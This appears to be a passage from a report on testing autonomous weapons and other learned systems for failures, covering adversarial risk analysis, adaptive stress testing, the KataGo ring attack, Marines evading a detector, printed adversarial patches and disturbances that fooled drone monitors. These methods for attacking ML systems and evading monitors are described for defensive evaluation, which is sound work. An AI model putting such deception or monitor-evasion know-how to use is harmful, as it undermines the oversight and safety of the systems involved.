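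Planners can use adversarial risk analysis to estimate which option an opponent would choose. As Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, the analyst writes out the decision from the opponent's side, including the possible actions, their chances of success and what each outcome is worth to the opponent. The analyst does not know these chances or values, so they assign each a probability distribution. A computer draws one number from each distribution, finds the opponent's best action given those numbers, and repeats this many times. The estimated probability of an action is the share of draws in which it is best.

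For pocket B, planners might simulate 10,000 possible enemies and find that 2,000 would think it worth experimenting with decoys. If testers think one in ten of those would come across the arrangement, D is 2%. B then scores 0.0048, nearly five times A's score.

Banks and colleagues prefer adversarial risk analysis to standard game theory, which they criticise for assuming that the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible and so recommending expensive protection. They also object that game theory usually requires each side to know the other's beliefs. Both criticisms are reasonable when the enemy is poorly informed. But assuming the worst also protects planners who have misjudged the enemy, and adversarial risk analysis gives up some of that protection. Planners can recover part of it by combining several models of how the enemy decides, such as one in which the enemy repeats familiar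 tactics and one in which it anticipates what testers have checked.

*Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) applied the method to a convoy choosing its route during an urban insurgency. The method gave the convoy's planner an advantage in a designed experiment, but the opponent in that experiment knew the payoffs and costs of every route perfectly. The result therefore does not cover an enemy who is still learning how a weapon behaves.

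### When the discovery probability is a guess

Banks and colleagues say that the probability of each enemy action is the hardest input to obtain. Brown and Cox argue that estimates of these probabilities may be worse than useless when the attacker knows more than the analysts.

There is some experimental evidence on how well people make such forecasts. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2019 experiment in which 96 people judged whether three public figures would take certain actions within 30 days, such as Theresa May calling an election. Participants first gave a direct probability. They then estimated how likely success would have to be for the person to act, and how likely success was. Combining these two estimates, with an allowance for uncertainty, gave better forecasts than the direct guesses, but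 about half of the combined forecasts still scored worse than answering 50% would have. Averaging only the participants who had answered consistently on all three questions gave a better error score, 0.194 compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

The participants were not intelligence analysts, and the experiment used only three questions. Still, it gives no reason to trust a discovery probability stated to two decimal places.

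Planners may not need a single value for D, because the choice between A and B depends only on whether D is above 0.42%. Analysts who disagree about whether D is 1% or 30% can still agree that B should be repaired first. If their range runs from 0.1% to 5%, they can compare how many failures each wrong choice would allow. If D is 5%, repairing only A would prevent one failure in 1,000 sorties but allow 12. If D is 0.1%, repairing only B would prevent 0.24 failures in 1,000 sorties but allow one. B is therefore the safer choice.

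Break-even points can themselves be wrong. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a defence called adversarial logit pairing was worth using if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, argues there that assuming an attacker is never present is usually too optimistic, and that assuming one is always present is too pessimistic. In the same month, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released version of the defence for longer. It classified 0.6% of attacked images correctly, compared with a claimed 27.9%, although the developers said the claimed figure came from different models.

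An error of that size can reverse a decision. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy by two percentage points when no attacker is present and raises it by 26 points under attack. The defence is worth using if attackers are present more than about 7% of the time. If a better attack cuts the gain to 0.6 points, that threshold rises to 77%. Planners therefore need a range for G as well as for D. If G could be from 5% to 30%, the discovery probability above which B outranks A is somewhere between 0.33% and 2%.

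Estimates can also improve during service. *Danger Zone Terrorism Risk Theory Practice and Evolution*, a primer on terrorism risk, proposes a Bayesian framework for revising analysts' initial estimates. Suppose planners think there is a 2% chance that the enemy already knows of pocket B's arrangement, and a sortie then encounters it. If an enemy who knew would try it on 30% of sorties, and chance would produce it on one in a million, the probability that the enemy knows rises above 99.9%. The update depends on somebody recognising the arrangement, which requires testers to have found B or at least recorded decoys of that kind as suspicious.

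### A stopping rule in two parts

A single score is useful for deciding what to test next, but it is a poor stopping rule, because a low guess for D could hide a serious weakness behind a good record in ordinary conditions. Testers should stop only when both of these conditions hold:

- Tests drawn from the profile show that natural failures are below a stated limit, even if conditions become M times as frequent as the profile predicted.
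- For every kind of action in a stated threat model, the upper limit on D × G is below a stated limit on failures caused by the enemy.

Suppose both limits are 1 in 1,000 and M is 3 for natural changes. Meeting the profile condition then takes about 9,000 tests without a failure. Testers cannot measure G for a pocket they have not found, but the enemy's supplies limit how high it can be. If G can be at most 24%, testers must show that D is below 0.42%. If failures turn up at a constant rate per unit of effort, as assumed earlier, red teams would have to put in about 720 times the enemy's effort without finding a way to make the weapon fail.

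Few programmes could manage that, but better design and faster repair can replace much of the search. If engineers could repair any exploited pocket within 50 sorties, and the enemy could not find another in the next 950, D would only have to be below 8.3%. Red teams would then need about 34 times the enemy's effort. If a second sensor also made deception take ten times as much effort, red teams would need less than twice the enemy's effort. For deceptions with only a few adjustable conditions, testers could instead try evenly spaced combinations of those conditions.

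Strong results on one condition cannot make up for failure on the other. A team that had flown ten million sorties without a failure in ordinary weather would still need to test decoys, and a year of expert attacks would not show how often the weapon fails in rain. If testers support each limit at 95% confidence, they can be at least 90% confident that both hold and that the combined failure probability is at most 2 in 1,000.

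The report of the result has to include M, the threat model and the red teams' effort, so that commanders can recognise when the result no longer applies. The profile condition would have to be reassessed after a rainy season with four times the expected number of wet sorties. If the enemy captured an intact munition, the enemy condition would have to be reassessed too, even if the enemy had not yet changed its tactics.

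## What simulation experiments find under each aim

Simulators let researchers compare ways of searching for failures by changing only the search while testing the same system. The search software runs a scenario, scores the result and uses the score to choose the next scenario. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) separates three aims for such a search: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A search designed for one aim can do badly at the others.

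### The most likely path to a failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a US system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their course. The search software controls the disturbances in the simulator, in this case the pilots' own manoeuvres, and receives a score for each simulated flight:

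score = Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + R if the flight ends in a failure, or − d if it does not

Here p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the disturbance xₜ that the software chose at step t, given the situation sₜ. R is a fixed bonus, and d is the miss distance, or how close the aircraft came to each other.

Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying probabilities. Suppose one collision requires five manoeuvres that each have a 1 in 10 chance, and another requires three that each have a 1 in 100 chance. The first loses 5 × 2.3 = 11.5 points and the second loses 3 × 4.6 = 13.8, so the first scores higher, and it is ten times as likely. The bonus has to be large because otherwise uneventful flights would score highest. The miss distance guides the search before it has found any failure, since a flight that passes within 600 feet is a better starting point than one that passes at 6,000.

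Lee and colleagues took 100 starting situations for two aircraft from a statistical model of US radar data. From each start, the software simulated 2,000 flights of up to 50 steps, varying how the pilots accelerated, turned and changed height. It found a near-collision, meaning the aircraft were less than 100 feet apart vertically and 500 feet apart horizontally, from 18 of the 100 starts. With three aircraft and 1,000 flights per start, it found one from 25 of 100 starts. When they repeated the two-aircraft search with a limit on computing time, ordinary random simulation found no near-collisions in the same time.

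The 18% is the search's success rate and is weak evidence of how safe the system is. In almost six million random encounters, a later prototype had a near-collision rate of about 1.7 in 10,000. The other 82 searches are also hard to interpret because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a search that finds no near-collision may mean that none was possible from that starting point or that the software failed to find one.

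Several of the near-collisions involved two aircraft flying level at different heights until one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other as they passed. The designers could have made ACAS X intervene earlier, but pilots would then have received more unnecessary alerts. Pilots rarely fly like that, and Lee and colleagues advise taking this into account when weighing such cases. This is sensible for airliners but would be a mistake for a weapon, because an enemy pilot who learned of the weakness would fly that way on purpose.

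In the earlier example, the same scoring would favor pocket A (low sun on wet ground) over pocket B (the cheap decoy arrangement). A is 1,000 times as likely, so it would score 6.9 points higher, and a search that could reach both from one starting point would report A and not B. The search might still report B after engineers had repaired A, or if it started at noon, when A cannot occur. If the model of disturbances leaves out decoys, the search will never report B, and neither will random draws from the profile.

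Adaptive stress testing can also rank natural failures wrongly, because it compares the probabilities of single paths, and a pocket of failures may contain many paths. For example, a pocket of a thousand paths, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000, has a total probability of 1 in 1,000. The search would still rank it below a pocket with a single path of probability 1 in 100,000, which would cause a hundredth as many failures.

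A variant of the method searches for cases in which one system fails and another does not. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with the older system it was due to replace. They ran 2,700 searches for cases in which only ACAS X failed and 2,700 for cases in which only the older system did, and kept the ten best paths from each search. They found 28 paths, from 10 starting situations, on which only ACAS X had a near-collision, and 39 paths, from 22 situations, on which only the older system had one. A munition's testers could use this method after retraining its recognition model, to look for failures that the old version did not have.

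Researchers later extended adaptive stress testing to other systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) reports that the method found more failures than random simulation or an older search method, and that those failures were more severe and more likely to occur. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), researchers have since applied it to self-driving cars and large language models.

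In the 2026 ship experiments, Sitorus and colleagues let the software steer several vessels at once towards a ship with an automatic collision-avoidance system. Their scoring rewards chances to intercept the ship and penalises abrupt turns. The trained search worked across different traffic situations, and they could also adapt it to another version of the avoidance system. Reusing the search this way saves testers time after each software update. However, the penalty keeps the attacking ships close to normal behaviour, so the search will tend to miss failures that only a reckless or hostile captain would cause.

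### Faster searches of ordinary conditions

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested each system only in conditions it would ordinarily meet, but chose the conditions most likely to make it fail. One system was a simulated racing car on randomly generated tracks, and the other was a simulated humanoid robot that started in random postures and had to stay standing. After training, a typical humanoid fell only about once in 110,000 attempts, so there were too few falls to learn from.

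They solved this problem by using failures from earlier in training, when the same car or robot was less capable. A neural network learned from these records to predict which tracks or postures were dangerous. The search then drew a batch of ordinary starting conditions, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the car or robot failed. Drawing and scoring a condition takes far less computation than running the simulation.

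| Median number of simulated runs, or runs needed | Driving | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| First failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Failure rate to within a factor of three, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Failure rate to within a factor of three, guided sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

Across five trained versions of each system, the guided search needed a median of 198 times fewer runs than random testing to find the first failure in driving, and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Random testing would have taken an expected 77 hours to find a failure in the humanoid. The guided search took six minutes, after 70 minutes of training for the predictor.

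The lower half of the table concerns the failure rate in ordinary use, which a search for dangerous cases would normally exaggerate. Uesato and colleagues corrected for this by giving each failure a weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ [P(x)/q(x)] × c(x)

P(x) is how often condition x occurs in ordinary use, q(x) is how often the sampling chooses it, and c(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the sampling chooses dusk 50 times as often as it occurs in use, each failure at dusk counts as a fiftieth of a failure. Testers can therefore use guided tests to estimate L, the failure probability under the operational profile, without a separate random sample. To do this, they must know q, and the sampling must have some chance of choosing every condition in which the system could fail. In these experiments the predictor was fixed before sampling began, which avoids the adaptive bias that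 affects fuzzers.

Guided testing also helped choose between versions of the humanoid. Random testing produced no failures in 36 of the 50 versions, so it could not rank those 36. Using guided estimates, Uesato and colleagues picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one they could have expected to pick with random testing.

The speed depends on whether the finished system fails in ways that resemble its earlier failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor would be inadequate if the earlier and later failures had nothing in common. They also tried repeating the situations that had caused failures in training. For one of the five humanoids, this found no failures, although that humanoid could still fall in other situations.

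This search would find pocket A quickly, since a training run would include many sorties in low sun. Pocket B would be much harder to find, because a training run of 300,000 sorties drawn from the profile would have only a 26% chance of including its decoy arrangement even once. The predictor would therefore probably have no direct example, though it might still give B a high score if similar arrangements had caused earlier versions to fail. Uesato and colleagues deliberately kept the search within the ordinary distribution, so their figures are strong evidence about finding rare natural failures but weak evidence about finding failures an enemy could create.

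### Mapping the edge of failure

Other researchers ignore likelihood and look for scenarios where a small change causes a large change in performance. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory developed for military test ranges. Ranges can run very few live tests, and the tool helps planners choose the most informative ones.

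In one test case, a simulated undersea vehicle had to reach a point on the far side of a two-kilometre area and return to a recovery point before its battery ran out. Three square obstacles, each 400 metres wide, could lie anywhere in between. The search varied the two coordinates of each obstacle, for a total of six inputs.

The tool fits a statistical model to the missions it has run so far. For any untried layout, the model predicts the vehicle's performance and how uncertain that prediction is. The tool gives priority to testing layouts where predicted performance changes steeply and the prediction is still uncertain. If it ignored uncertainty, it would keep returning to steep changes it had already mapped. A second program then groups the results and identifies pairs of similar layouts with different outcomes, such as one in which the vehicle gets home and one in which it does not.

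Mullins and colleagues tested the search on mathematical functions with known edges. It covered nearly all of an edge with fewer than half as many samples as a method that spreads its samples evenly. Adding a third input greatly increased the number of samples both needed, so the advantage may not be enough for a weapon with dozens of relevant conditions. After the search, they used two methods to identify which samples lay near an edge. On one function with 5,000 samples, one method identified only a third of the samples near an edge, while the other identified 88%.

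This search does not account for how often a scenario occurs. It would therefore have a reasonable chance of finding pocket B, but would spend just as much effort on pocket C, the three simultaneous faults, if performance changed as steeply there. The tool also does not assess which conditions an enemy has the means to create. Planners would have to account for that when they choose which inputs to vary. In the undersea test, the inputs were the positions of stationary obstacles, so there was no opponent, despite the tool's name.

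A map of the edges between success and failure can still be useful against an enemy. If moving one obstacle by 20 metres turns a successful mission into a lost vehicle, an enemy who can move obstacles can cause that loss with little effort. Testers could measure the distance from common scenarios to the nearest edge and treat the shortest distances as the most urgent, provided they convert metres into the effort the enemy would need.

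*A Multi-output Gaussian Process Regression with Negative Transfer Mitigation* (2025) describes sampling guided by a statistical model as one of the main techniques for finding scenarios at the edge of a drone group's performance.

These methods can miss a small pocket of failures if the weapon's score doesn't change near it. With a simple pass or fail, the score stays the same until a test lands inside the pocket. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) describes the same problem in systems that learn by trial and error. In a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, every successful test gets the same score, so the scores can't guide a search toward failures.

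Their alternative starts with the hardest version of the task, such as the highest initial speed, and then places each new test far from the earlier ones. This took less than half the testing effort of random testing. Some of the failures formed solid blocks and others were isolated points. An enemy can exploit a block, but can hardly hit an isolated point on purpose if it has only coarse control over the conditions. Many isolated points could still add up to a noticeable failure rate in ordinary use, but evenly spaced tests are a slow way to measure that rate.

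### Combining likelihood with other aims

Zhao and colleagues, who argued in 2021 for searching the high-probability parts of the profile, call the small disturbances that cause errors there operational adversarial examples. They distinguish these from disturbances that are merely realistic. A picture of a tank in deep snow is realistic, but a munition deployed in a desert will never encounter that scene. A search that checks only for realism could use up its test runs on such irrelevant scenes.

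The 2021 paper proposes a testing loop. Testers learn the operational profile and choose starting inputs that are both common and likely to be close to an error. They vary each input while keeping it natural, retrain the model on the errors they find, and estimate its reliability, repeating this until the reliability is high enough. Naturalness replaces the profile for individual inputs, because nobody can say how often one exact image will occur. The paper contains no experiments, so it supports the argument for weighting by use but does not show how much testing the loop would save.

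*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) tests a search for failures that are both likely and different from each other, on self-driving, robot manipulation and a four-legged robot. The search does many runs on a simulator or a similar system, where runs take fewer resources, and corrects the resulting predictions with a few runs on the real target. It found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods, including severe ones that the others missed.

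Variety matters because a high failure count can consist mostly of repeats. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) cites a tool that generated 330 driving scenarios, 52 of which ended in accidents. Only four of the accidents were distinct, and the other 48 repeated them with differences that should not have affected the car. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) compares search methods on the variety and quality of the failures they find as well as on efficiency.

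Requiring variety makes a search less likely to stop at pocket A, but preferring realistic scenarios still makes it less likely to find pocket B. A team could treat deliberate deceptions as a separate class with its own share of the tests. The search would then look for likely failures within that class, without anyone first having to judge whether deception was likely.

An enemy may also value failures that the weapon's owners do not notice. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (Panda, 2026) searched a drone navigation simulator for disturbances that would do the most harm while looking normal to the drone's monitors. Under the disturbances it found, mission success fell from about 98% to 28–29%, and the median collision rate rose from 2% to at least 70%. One monitor raised an alarm in almost every run with a conventional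 disturbance, but in only 10–15% of the runs with these disturbances.

This is a simulation of one design, so the percentages may not apply to other drones. But the result weakens the assumption, used in the earlier break-even figures, that engineers could notice and repair an exploited pocket within 50 sorties. If the monitors detect nothing unusual, engineers may blame the losses on the weather or the operator. A search guided only by natural likelihood would be unlikely to test disturbances that the monitors miss, and a search guided only by harm might stop at a cruder disturbance that they would detect.

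### Does passing a hard test imply passing easier ones?

Testers would need only a worst-case search, for the most difficult conditions an enemy can create, if a weapon that passed tests in those conditions could be relied on to pass all easier tests.

Li and colleagues checked this assumption on eight openly available autopilots for cars. Four consist of separate modules for tasks such as planning, and four use AI to go more or less directly from sensor data to driving. The tests covered merging, changing lanes, and crossing intersections with yield signs or traffic lights. In each test, the car had to decide whether to go before an approaching vehicle or wait for it to pass.

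They define one test as harder than another if every way of driving that is safe in the harder test is also safe in the easier one, and the easier one has additional safe options. For example, moving the approaching vehicle farther away makes the test easier. An autopilot that passed the harder test could therefore pass the easier one by driving the same way.

Five of the eight autopilots sometimes passed a harder test but had a safety failure in an easier one. This happened in 1.7% to 7.3% of the tests in the scenario types where it occurred. It affected all four AI-based autopilots but only one of the modular ones, Apollo, which failed this way only when changing lanes. Lin and colleagues cite a similar finding for other learned systems, so they spread their tests widely after trying the hardest ones.

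A carefully designed weapon may behave more consistently than the research software tested in these simulations, but there is no good reason to assume that it will, especially if it relies on a trained model. Suppose a munition copes with the most elaborate decoys but strikes the wrong object in 4% of simple scenes, and such scenes make up a tenth of its sorties. It would fail on 4 sorties in 1,000, four times the limit used in the earlier examples. A worst-case search would miss these failures, while about 750 random tests from the profile would have a 95% chance of producing at least one.

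Other inconsistencies weaken the case for testing one scenario to represent a whole group. Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which autopilots passed a test but failed after testers rotated the same traffic on the map. In their own tests, one AI-based autopilot merged safely ahead of a vehicle 35 metres from the merge point. When they added a second vehicle behind the first, 45 metres from the merge point, the autopilot waited for both to pass, although the second vehicle should have made no difference. Waiting did no harm there, but a munition that reacted to irrelevant objects would give an enemy more ways to influence it.

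The most common failures occurred in difficult cases. All eight autopilots sometimes went ahead when they should have waited, usually close to the point where going first was only just possible. At intersections with yield signs, seven of them failed this way in 47% to 72% of tests. This supports searching for edges, as the Range Adversarial Planning Tool does, but not searching only for edges, because the failures in easier cases were away from the edge, where nobody had reason to expect them.

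### What a simulated enemy leaves out

Civilian researchers often discard failures in which another road user behaved unreasonably. If a search tool makes a truck swerve into a car that cannot avoid it, blaming the car's software makes little sense. Li and colleagues cite an analysis that attributed 151 of the 192 accidents one search tool produced to the other vehicle. In another set, the other vehicles caused all 1,109 accidents.

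Weapons testers cannot apply the same filter, because an enemy has no duty to behave reasonably. They do need to separate failures that a better design could prevent from those that no design could. Engineers should fix the preventable failures, and commanders need to know where the others could occur, so that they don't use the weapon there. Discarding both kinds would hide the conditions an enemy is most likely to seek.

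Testers could change the score in adaptive stress testing to look for the failure an enemy could cause with the fewest resources. They would replace the logarithm of each disturbance's probability with the negative of the resources each enemy action requires. A failure that takes two dummy vehicles would then score higher than one that takes twenty. To represent an enemy who wants to cause an incident, they could also give the bonus for a strike on an ally's convoy instead of for any failure.

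Even then, the simulated enemy can use only the actions programmers have given it. In the ACAS X experiments, the sensors had no noise and every pilot obeyed instructions after a fixed delay, so the search could not have revealed a collision that depended on a false sensor reading or a pilot who ignored the warning.

The software also has advantages that an enemy lacks. It can easily restart the same encounter 2,000 times, and it receives the exact miss distance after each attempt. An enemy may get only a few dozen attempts, in changing weather, and see only whether the munition hit something. A successful search therefore shows that a failure is possible under the simulated conditions, but does not give D, the probability that the enemy will discover it. Testers can estimate D somewhat better by limiting the number of attempts and hiding the miss distance from the software, but they would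 still have to guess what the enemy already knows and how it learns from a failed attempt.

Finally, a failure in the simulator may not occur in the real system. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* describes this as a common problem, so its method uses part of the budget to test the real system. A simulator that renders decoys badly can create false pockets as well as conceal real ones. Testers can rule out a false pocket by building the arrangement and flying the munition against it. A concealed pocket is harder to deal with, because the simulator shows no failure that would lead testers to build that arrangement.

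## Trials against opponents who adapt

In a few experiments, a person or a learning program studies a working system, tries to make it fail, and changes approach after each attempt. The most thorough of these use the board game Go, in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture any group of stones they enclose.

### The hidden weakness in KataGo

KataGo, a Go program first published in 2019, learned by playing against itself and played far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. KataGo stayed fixed during training, but the attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position to predict its likely reply.

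The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, choosing each move without looking ahead. The attacker led KataGo to pass too early, ending the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

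Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the repaired version, rather than testing that version only against known attacks. The new attacker led KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. A human would avoid this mistake. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

| Positions KataGo examined before each move | Games | Games the attacker won |
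| --- | --- | --- |
| None (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for the repaired version and the last two for the original. At 4,096 positions KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and at ten million it takes over an hour per move on an expensive home computer. More search helped, but 50 games are too few to measure precisely how much. The true figure in the last row could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

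The ring attacker needed 14% of KataGo's training effort, or about 22 days on 100 graphics processors. That is 109 times as much as the first attacker needed, so a red team that had based its budget on the first attack might have stopped searching too early.

Both attackers lose to human amateurs at Go. People can copy the ring attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's game records and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the attack to beat four more Go programs.

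### Negligible likelihood, high reachability

Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against KataGo and analysing games with it for about three years when Wang and colleagues published the attack. As far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness. The positions it depends on must therefore be very rare in ordinary play, although nobody has measured how rare.

Suppose that KataGo's weakness decides one ordinary game in 100,000. A tester who drew 3,000 games from the operational profile would then have only a 3% chance of seeing the failure. The attacker causes it in roughly 97% of games, so the density ratio would be about 97,000. The ratio was 240,000 for pocket B, the cheap decoy arrangement, but pocket B was invented for illustration. KataGo's weakness is the clearest published example of a real failure that has a negligible operational likelihood but is easy for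 an opponent to cause.

The history of the attack also shows that the enemy discovery probability can change suddenly. It was apparently low while people only played against KataGo, and rose when somebody trained a program to search for weaknesses. Once the game records were public, a good player could use the attack without repeating the search. A planner who estimated the discovery probability of a weapon's failure from three years of service without incident could therefore underestimate it.

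### Three defences, and new attackers for each

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The existing attacker's win rate fell steadily, reaching zero in 50 games against one later version. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50% more training, and it won 47% of 400 games against that version, using a slightly different form of the ring.

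Tseng, McLean and colleagues examined this defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), after KataGo had received more than twice as much of the special training. They also tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from the kind KataGo uses.

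| Defence | Games won by earlier attackers | Games won by newly trained attackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on ring positions | 0% | 91% with light search; 56% against a later version with heavy search |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 81% with light search; 42% with heavy search |
| Different neural network | 2.5% with light search | 78% with heavy search |

In light search, the defending program examined 512 positions per move, which is already enough for KataGo to be superhuman. In heavy search, it examined 65,536. The attacker that won 91% took 6% as much computing to train as the version it beat, and it used a new trick that did not involve a ring. The attacker that won 81% took less than 5%, and the one that won 42% took about 26%. Nearly all the other reliable attacks were variations on the ring, and a human expert could copy several of them.

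The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against light search won only 4% when the same program examined 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. But in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

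Six superhuman Go programs reported to be vulnerable to the ring attack had all looked reliable in ordinary play. This is weaker evidence than six independent failures, because the programs probably learned in much the same way, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that learning through self-play causes the weakness. Researchers also choose which systems to attack and are more likely to publish when they succeed, so the experiments can't be used to estimate what share of reliable-looking systems have a failure that an opponent can trigger. They do show that excellent average performance is no reason to assume a system has no such failure.

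### How a battlefield differs

The Go attackers had far better access to their target than most enemies would. They could play as many games as their computing power allowed against a copy that never changed, and they lost only computing time when an attack failed. An enemy facing a loitering munition gets far fewer attempts and may lose a vehicle in each failed one.

In Go, both players also see the whole board, and the attacker learns the exact result. An enemy on the ground may not know which sensor a munition was using, or whether it missed because of the decoys or a gust of wind. The enemy also can't place decoys as precisely as a player places stones.

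These differences mostly make a trick harder to discover, and they protect a weapon much less once somebody knows it. The Go expert needed game records, but not access to KataGo's network. When Wang and colleagues tried their attacker on two programs it had never played, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games, but people using the same idea beat both. A person who understands why a trick works can adapt it to a new target, so testers should not assume that soldiers could do no better with it than an automatic attack does.

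In other respects, a Go program is easier to defend than an autonomous weapon. A Go player has a limited number of legal moves under fixed rules, while an enemy can use paint, smoke, dummy vehicles, jamming or anything else available. Tseng and colleagues failed to achieve robustness in Go, and they expect it to be harder to achieve in more open-ended settings.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

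A less formal trial shows that an adaptive opponent may need little equipment. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes it in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. It tested a person detector from Squad X, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). According to Business Insider, engineers spent six days with a team of Marines improving the detector. The engineers then placed it in the middle of a traffic circle, and eight Marines tried to touch it without being detected.

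Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* says that the Marines worked out how to beat the camera's detector in a single day. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two others hid under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way, and another walked along holding branches from a fir tree. The detector missed them, although any human sentry would have noticed.

The detector had learned from people moving normally, and people almost never somersault across open ground. A test drawn from the operational profile would have contained no such approach, and a developer could have called including one absurd. But a box costs almost nothing, so the approach is well inside any reasonable reachable set.

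The Marines did not have the detector's code and could not measure its confidence, but they had watched it work for six days, which many enemies could not do. The only source is one participant's account in a book, with no published record of which approaches failed or how the detector performed on other days. Squad X was also meant to help soldiers notice what was around them, not to select targets. The trial is good evidence that failures of this kind can be easy to cause, but it does not establish a failure rate for a fielded weapon.

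### Printed patterns outdoors

Researchers have tested aerial detectors against computer-designed coloured patterns meant to make them miss a vehicle or detect one that is not there. These patterns often work very well when a program adds them to stored images, but results outdoors have been mixed.

Researchers from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Georgetown University reached the most sceptical conclusion. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep on a desert property in California, with and without printed patterns meant to fool the detector. They ran four versions of a standard detector on the footage, most of it taken from 400 feet. Bright sun caused glare, and dust and trees partly hid the vehicle. The researchers call the physical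 attacks "entirely ineffective" and suggest that people may have overstated the threat from such patterns.

They also list good reasons not to generalise. They tested only a small part of the possible conditions, judged some results by eye, and designed the patterns with existing image collections that differed noticeably from the desert scene. An enemy could photograph its own terrain, see which patterns failed there, and print better ones.

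Attacks succeeded in two other tests. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) reports that adversarial patterns deceived a car detector, though their effect depended on light, weather, season and distance. An enemy who knew this could choose when to rely on them. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports that patterns placed beside a target, not on it, deceived detectors in physical experiments with scaled-down scenes.

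*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), the most recent test, compared the same designs on screen and outdoors. The best design on screen surrounded the car and cut the detector's confidence by about 86%. Outdoors, a roof design worked best, cutting confidence by 66% to 80%. A test team that ranked the designs using only a simulator would therefore have ranked them wrongly and might have used its outdoor trials on a weaker one. Simulating bad weather during the design process did not reliably improve the designs.

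Lower confidence does not always make a detector miss its target. If a detector normally gives a car a score of 0.9, a drop to 34% of that score leaves about 0.31. A system that reports anything above 0.5 would miss the car, but one that reports anything above 0.25 would still find it. Woo and Lee also say that they gave their attacker full knowledge of the detector, so their result is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of what an uninformed enemy would achieve.

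The studies used different detectors, patterns and scenes, so their disagreement does not show which condition decides the outcome. It does give testers a reason to try physical deceptions outdoors before deciding whether a weapon is vulnerable. Testers should still try cruder tricks first, since the Marines needed no pattern.

### From fixed attack lists to adaptive red teams

DARPA has run two programmes on deceiving AI. It announced the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), in 2019. DARPA (2019) observed that most defences at the time protected only against specific, predefined attacks. GARD was meant to produce defences that worked against broad categories of attack, and to test them in realistic scenarios.

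According to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme produced a virtual testbed, a toolbox of attacks and defences, a collection of images of printed patterns in real scenes, and a set of deliberately simple defences on which researchers can practise finding weaknesses. The simple defences are useful because an evaluator who cannot break a defence known to be weak should not certify a stronger one.

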